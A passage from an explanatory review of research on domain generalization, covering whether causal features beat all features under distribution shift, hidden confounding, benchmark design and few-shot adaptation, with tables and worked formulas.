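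They sorted the features by consulting published research and a medical practitioner. A feature is *causal* if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects it. The *arguably causal* set contains the causal features, features that affect the label but may also be affected by it, and features that plausibly affect the label. A feature is *anti-causal* if the label almost certainly affects it and it is hard to argue that the feature affects the label.

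In one task, the model predicts whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, and the domains are racial groups. Nastl and Hardt classed sex, education, marital status and former smoking as causal. Obesity is only arguably causal, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. Diet and exercise are also only arguably causal, because a diagnosis gives people a reason to change their habits. High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and strokes are anti-causal, because diabetes makes them more likely. Health insurance is also anti-causal, because the cost of treatment encourages patients to get it.

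The number of features in each set varied widely:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained tree ensembles such as XGBoost, several kinds of neural network, and methods designed for changing environments. They tried 50 settings per method and selected the model with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. They then measured its accuracy on unseen data from both the training domains and the new domain. The main experiments involved about 42,000 models.

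On all 16 tasks, the full set of features gave the highest accuracy both in and out of domain, up to statistical error. The arguably causal set did better than the causal one on all 16. On seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less in a new domain with all features than with the causal features. The drop was smaller with the causal features only on hospital mortality, because the causal model predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone. On seven of the 16 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome.

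The small causal sets are a weak test of the theory, which guarantees stability only given all the direct causes of the label. Five features out of 7,491 are unlikely to include every cause of death in hospital. The arguably causal sets come closer to meeting this condition, but they were no more stable than the full sets. On 15 of the 16 tasks, the drops in accuracy for the two sets were indistinguishable.

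More surprisingly, adding anti-causal features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain on all five tasks that had them. On their own, the anti-causal features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

IRM, REx and three related methods need at least two training domains, so they were tested on the eight tasks that had them. They did not outperform standard models trained on the arguably causal features on any of these tasks. Algorithms that search for the causal graph did not help either. Invariant causal prediction returned features on only one of six tasks. The PC algorithm did so on four of 14, and it listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although the causation surely runs the other way.

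Nastl and Hardt also checked whether misclassified features could explain the results. They removed causal features one at a time, added other features to the arguably causal sets, and tried 500 random subsets per task. Subsets clearly beat the full feature set on only one task, ASSISTments, which is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. All of these subsets left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. That skill almost certainly affects the answer, so this exception does not favour causal predictors either.

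### How Nastl and Hardt interpret the result

Nastl and Hardt do not think their findings contradict the theory, which guarantees the causal predictor the lowest error only in the worst case. In their simulations, causal features were the best choice only under a strong shift. They conclude that common tabular datasets are unlikely to meet the theory's assumptions, and that advocates of causal methods should provide real datasets where the methods succeed.

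They add that social scientists would not expect causal relations to be the same everywhere. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less so in California. Class size has a causal effect in both states, but the effect depends on other conditions that differ between them.

They also suggest why using all the features works so well. If domains differ only in how common each combination of features is, the most accurate classification rule in one domain is the most accurate in all of them. A flexible model with enough data will come close to that rule, whatever the causal graph, and removing features can only lose information.

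The results may not extend to images. Nastl and Hardt mention promising results that Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024) obtained on camera-trap photographs in *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*. That paper divides the causal graphs in the literature into those for which ERM already learns a stable representation and those for which it does not, so causal training has something to correct only in the second group.

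### Whether the causal features were stable

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full feature sets: income, public health coverage and voting. They looked at *concept shift*, a change between domains in how the label depends on the features. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal or arguably causal showed the largest shifts, including place of birth and race in the income task and age in the public coverage task. Many of the non-causal features showed little or no shift.

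This would explain why the full sets performed better, since they included stable features that the causal sets lacked. Machlanski and colleagues infer that either Nastl and Hardt misclassified some features or unrecorded variables confounded them. The features could also be causes whose relation to the label depends on other causes. For example, the link between place of birth and income can change when the education of migrants changes, even if no mechanism changes.

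In a simulation, Machlanski and colleagues then showed when a causal predictor wins. The label depends on a causal feature $X$ and a list of other features $R$:

$$Y = aX + s\,b^{\top}R + \text{noise}$$

The noise has variance 1, and $s$ is 1 in training. Linear regression on all features does better than regression on $X$ alone if $s$ is still 1 in the test data, but worse if $s$ is −1, which reverses the relation between $R$ and the label.

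The formula also shows how large the change has to be. Suppose that all the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and that training data are unlimited. The expected squared errors are then

$$\text{all features: } 1 + (1-s)^2\|b\|^2, \qquad X \text{ alone: } 1 + s^2\|b\|^2$$

The causal predictor is better only if $s$ is below one half. The other features can therefore lose almost half of their influence before ignoring them improves prediction.

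However, $R$ appears in the equation that generates $Y$. If the equation is read as a causal model, $R$ is a cause of $Y$ with a changing effect, rather than a non-causal feature. The simulation shows that features with an unstable relation to the label are harmful, which is true regardless of the direction of causation.

Machlanski and colleagues criticise the original study for not checking whether features were stable before calling them causal. Such a check can use only the training domains, because designers have no labels from the new domain. Invariant causal prediction is one such check, and it returned features on only one task.

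### Hidden confounding shift

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, blame variables that nobody recorded. In their causal graph, an unobserved variable $U$ affects both the features $X$ and the label $Y$, and the environment $E$ determines the distribution of $U$:

$$E \rightarrow U, \qquad U \rightarrow X, \qquad U \rightarrow Y$$

Some of the features may also cause the label, and others may be effects of it. In a task that involves predicting who receives food stamps, $U$ could be a state's economic policy, which influences both household income and the chance of receiving help. When $U$ shifts, the distribution of the features, the frequency of the label and the relation between the two can all change at once. The relation given $U$ stays fixed, but the model cannot condition on $U$ because it is unobserved.

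A small example shows why a correct causal effect may be useless for prediction here. Let the label be $Y = X - 2U$, where $U$ is constant within each environment and $X$ varies around $U$ with variance 1. $U$ is 0 in one training environment and 10 in the other. Within each environment, $Y$ rises by 1 when $X$ rises by 1. But a regression on the pooled data gives a slope of −0.92, because the environment with the higher values of $X$ has the lower labels. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

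Suppose $U$ is 20 in a new environment, where $X$ averages 20 and the label averages −20. The pooled regression predicts about −19 on average. A rule with the correct slope of 1, and an intercept fitted to the average of the training data, predicts 10 on average. When $U$ is not observed, the rule with the right causal effect therefore predicts far worse than the rule with the wrong one. A model that also receives the average of $X$ in each environment can work out $U$ and predict the label exactly. In a similar simulation by Reddy and colleagues, IRM, REx and group DRO all learned a slope with the wrong sign, while a model given summary statistics for each environment learned the right one.

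Their theory measures success by the *mutual information* $I(Y;\hat Y)$, the amount by which knowing the prediction $\hat Y$ reduces uncertainty about the label. For a representation $\phi = \phi(X)$, they divide this into six terms:

$$I(Y;\hat Y) = I(\phi;Y \mid E) - I(\phi;Y \mid \hat Y) + \tfrac12\big[I(Y;E) + I(\phi;E) - I(\phi;E \mid Y) - I(Y;E \mid \phi)\big]$$

The first term, *conditional informativeness*, is the information the representation contains about the label within each environment. The second is information that the final classifier does not use. The four terms in brackets measure shifts between environments. From left to right, these are shifts in the label's frequency, in the representation, in the representation given the label, and in the label given the representation (concept shift).

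Reddy and colleagues argue that the bracket is zero if $U$ affects both $X$ and $Y$ and the features are either all causes or all effects of the label. The best strategy would then be to learn whatever predicts the label within each environment, even if the relation differs between environments, and invariance would not matter for its own sake.

The six-term formula is correct, but the argument that the bracket is zero does not hold in general. The argument uses the open paths in the graph to judge the relative size of the terms, but an open path shows only that a dependence is possible, not how strong it is. The pneumonia data provide a counterexample. Suppose the two hospitals contribute equally many images, with pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2%, and the representation contains only the hospital's mark. Within each hospital the mark provides no information about the label, but in the pooled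 data it provides about 0.16 bits, all of which the bracket accounts for. Reddy and colleagues report that the bracket was close to zero in many of their experiments on real data, so the simpler formula may be a fair approximation there.

### Added features as proxies

The same theory may explain why non-causal features help. If $U$ also affects a recorded variable that neither causes the label nor results from it, that variable is a *proxy* for $U$. A model that uses the proxy can partly adjust for the hidden confounder. Reddy and colleagues prove that adding features with further information about the label increases conditional informativeness and reduces concept shift. In simulations with a known graph, the error fell as they added more proxies.

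They also tested five methods on eight of Nastl and Hardt's tasks, with the same sets of features. They report average accuracies over five random choices of settings, without tuning.

| Method | In domain, all features | New domain, causal | New domain, arguably causal | New domain, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.2% | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Simple neural network | 83.6% | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
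| Group DRO | 78.4% | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 71.2% | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 59.7% | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Adding the arguably causal features to the causal ones raised accuracy in the new domain for every method, by up to 7 points. Adding the remaining features raised it only for XGBoost and IRM, and slightly lowered it for the other three. So most of the benefit attributed to "all features" came from features that may well be causes. Nastl and Hardt compared the best model for each feature set, and the result for XGBoost, the best model here, agrees with their finding. IRM and V-REx were not tuned, so they can probably do better than these results. In a separate comparison that Reddy and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, accuracy in the new domain was 80.9% for the neural network, 79.6% for group DRO and 65.5% for IRM.

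The evidence that hidden confounding caused the shifts in these datasets is weak. Reddy and colleagues estimated four kinds of shift, found all of them in every dataset, and took this as a sign of hidden confounding. But a change in the label's mechanism could produce the same result, and states have different rules about who can receive food stamps. The estimates of concept shift also cannot be right. The labels are yes-or-no, so no variable can provide more than 1 bit of information about them, yet seven of the eight estimates lie between 1.88 and 2.13.

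### Benchmarks in which the shortcut still works

Another reply is that most benchmarks never make the shortcut harmful. *Agreement-on-the-Line*, by Baek, Jiang and colleagues, describes a pattern that Miller and colleagues found on several benchmarks and named *accuracy on the line*. When researchers plot many models' out-of-domain accuracy against their in-domain accuracy, with the ends of the scale stretched, the points lie close to a rising straight line. If shortcuts raised accuracy in the training domain and lowered it elsewhere, the models with the best in-domain accuracy should often have done worse in the new domain. Many researchers therefore concluded that harmful shortcuts are rare.

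Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same pattern. They derive conditions under which a new domain reveals that a model relies on a shortcut, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears under them. According to an earlier workshop version, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the correlation between shortcut and label must reverse in the new domain, or the shortcut must become sufficiently noisy.

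A benchmark can still favour a shortcut that is less reliable there than in training. In the cows and camels example, a rule based on the background was right on 85% of the pooled training images, and one based on shape on 82%. Suppose the background matches the animal in 83% of images from a new country, and the shape rule is still right on 82%. The background rule is less accurate than before but still more accurate than the shape rule, so models that use it score higher. They score lower only when the match falls below 82%.

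Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined the datasets in DomainBed and in WILDS, a collection of naturally occurring shifts. Most showed accuracy on the line. They recommend that researchers choose datasets without it and look for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt the usual correlations. They also advise against averaging results over datasets, because this can hide the results from a few informative ones.

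Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with a model for detecting a collapsed lung on X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss patients who have not yet been treated. If a second hospital also X-rayed mostly treated patients, testing the model there would not expose the problem.

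This reply explains why ERM does well on such benchmarks, but it does not show how often real deployments resemble the harder tests. Selecting datasets on which the usual pattern fails is a sensible way to study reliance on shortcuts, but the results would be misleading as an estimate of how much accuracy a typical hospital would lose by using ERM.

### Subsets where better models do worse

A harmful shift can also affect part of a test set without showing in the average. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, used OODSelect to search for such parts. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. OODSelect then searches for the subset of a given size with the lowest correlation between the models' in-domain accuracy and their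 accuracy on the subset. They used one group of models to choose the subset and another to measure the correlation.

The table gives the largest subset they list with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Full test set | Subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
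| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (photographs and artwork) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, where the task is to decide whether an image shows any abnormality, the correlation was 0.86 on the whole test set and −0.60 on the subset. Patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, were over-represented in the subset. On the camera-trap images, the correlation was 0.89 overall and as low as −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 pictures. This subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots. The remaining pictures looked more like the training data, such as bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight.

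A search through thousands of examples could find an odd subset by chance. The separate test models are a good safeguard, because a chance pattern in one group of models should not recur in another. The result also held when the two groups had different architectures, such as ResNets and vision transformers, although the correlation was weaker. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect was not simply selecting difficult cases.

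It is less certain that shortcuts are the cause. If the new hospital labels some images by a different standard, a model that has learned the old standard well will disagree with those labels more often than a poor model. This also produces a negative correlation, without any shortcut. The test on frequently misclassified examples makes widespread labelling errors less likely, but it does not rule out a difference in standards for some kinds of patient. For most of the datasets, nobody has identified a shortcut. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues asked language and vision models to describe what the selected images had in common, the answers were inconsistent.

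### Using a few examples from the new environment

The tests so far assume that designers have no labels from the new environment. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, ask whether causal knowledge helps when they have a few. Their example is loosely based on skin cancer. Two causes, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as genetic predisposition and sun exposure, determine the label, and two symptoms are effects of it:

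$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + N_Y, \qquad X_3 = Y + N_3, \qquad X_4 = Y + N_4$$

Each noise term has variance 1. In the new population, the averages of both causes move by $t$, and so does the average of $X_3$ at a given value of $Y$. The mechanism of $X_4$ stays the same. Linear models trained on plentiful data from the old population then have these mean squared errors in the new one:

| Features used | Formula | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=3$ |
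|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Causes and the stable symptom $X_4$ | $1/2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | $1/3 + t^2/9$ | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

The full model gives $X_3$ a weight of one third, so a shift of $t$ moves its predictions by $t/3$ and adds $t^2/9$ to the error. The full model has the lowest error of the three for shifts below about 1.22, and it beats the model with causes alone for shifts up to about 2.45. The model with causes alone is never the best, because the stable symptom always adds information. This example satisfies all the causal assumptions and shows the same pattern that Nastl and Hardt found on real data.

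Training environments may not reveal which model to use. Suppose two training environments differ only in the average of $X_1$. Invariant causal prediction then returns $X_1$ alone, and its error in the new population grows without limit as $t$ grows. IRM, REx and group DRO return the full model, because the training data contain no evidence that $X_3$ can shift.

A few labelled examples from the new population can settle the choice. Kostin and colleagues train one linear model for each candidate set of features on the old data. Their procedure uses half of the new examples to discard candidates that look clearly worse than a model trained on the new data alone. It uses the other half to combine the remaining candidates and eliminate the weaker ones. If $\Delta$ is the difference in error between two candidates in the new population, the number of new examples needed to exploit the better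 one is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\Delta}$$

In the example, for the choice between the full model and the one with the stable symptom, $1/\Delta$ is 18 when $t=1$ but only 1.2 when $t=3$. Large shifts therefore make causal knowledge more valuable and easier to use. Kostin and colleagues prove that with substantially fewer than $1/\Delta$ examples, no algorithm can reliably do as well as the better candidate. Their guarantee covers linear models and requires a minimum number of new examples that grows with the number of features.

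They tried the procedure on sensor readings from the light tunnel, the optical device that Gamella and colleagues used, and on measurements of gene activity in human cells. In the gene data, no set of features passed the invariance tests, probably because many unrecorded variables affect the genes. They therefore started from all 512 possible sets. Since the procedure had no causal knowledge to use on the gene data, any success there shows the value of examples from the new environment.

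### Which explanations can hold together

The finite-sample results are consistent with all three replies, because they show that the best choice of features depends on the size of the shift. Machlanski and colleagues also largely agree with Reddy and colleagues. Both say that the recorded "causal" features did not include all the causes, and Machlanski and colleagues name unrecorded confounders as one possible reason for the shifts.

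Reddy and colleagues' explanation conflicts with the one that Nastl and Hardt suggest. The relation between the full set of features and the label stays the same if domains differ only in how common each combination of features is, but it generally changes if hidden confounding shifts. The two explanations cannot both be the main one for the same dataset, and better estimates of concept shift could help decide between them.

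The two papers led by Salaudeen also seem to disagree. One claims that most benchmarks contain no harmful shift in a shortcut, while the other finds apparently harmful shifts in several of the same benchmarks. Both can be right if the first claim is about average accuracy. On the chest X-rays, the model with the best in-domain accuracy is usually still the best choice for the new hospital as a whole, but it is often a poor choice for the patients in the subset.

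The replies differ most in the advice they imply. Reddy and colleagues recommend adding proxies for hidden confounders, while Salaudeen and colleagues want tests that penalise models for using unstable features. The same feature can be both a proxy and unstable. The marks on an X-ray, for example, are a proxy for the hospital, and they helped the pneumonia model at the two training hospitals but not in Indiana. A proxy helps if the hidden variable shifts but still affects the proxy and the label in the same way. It becomes a harmful shortcut if either effect changes, or if the hidden variable takes a value absent from the training data.
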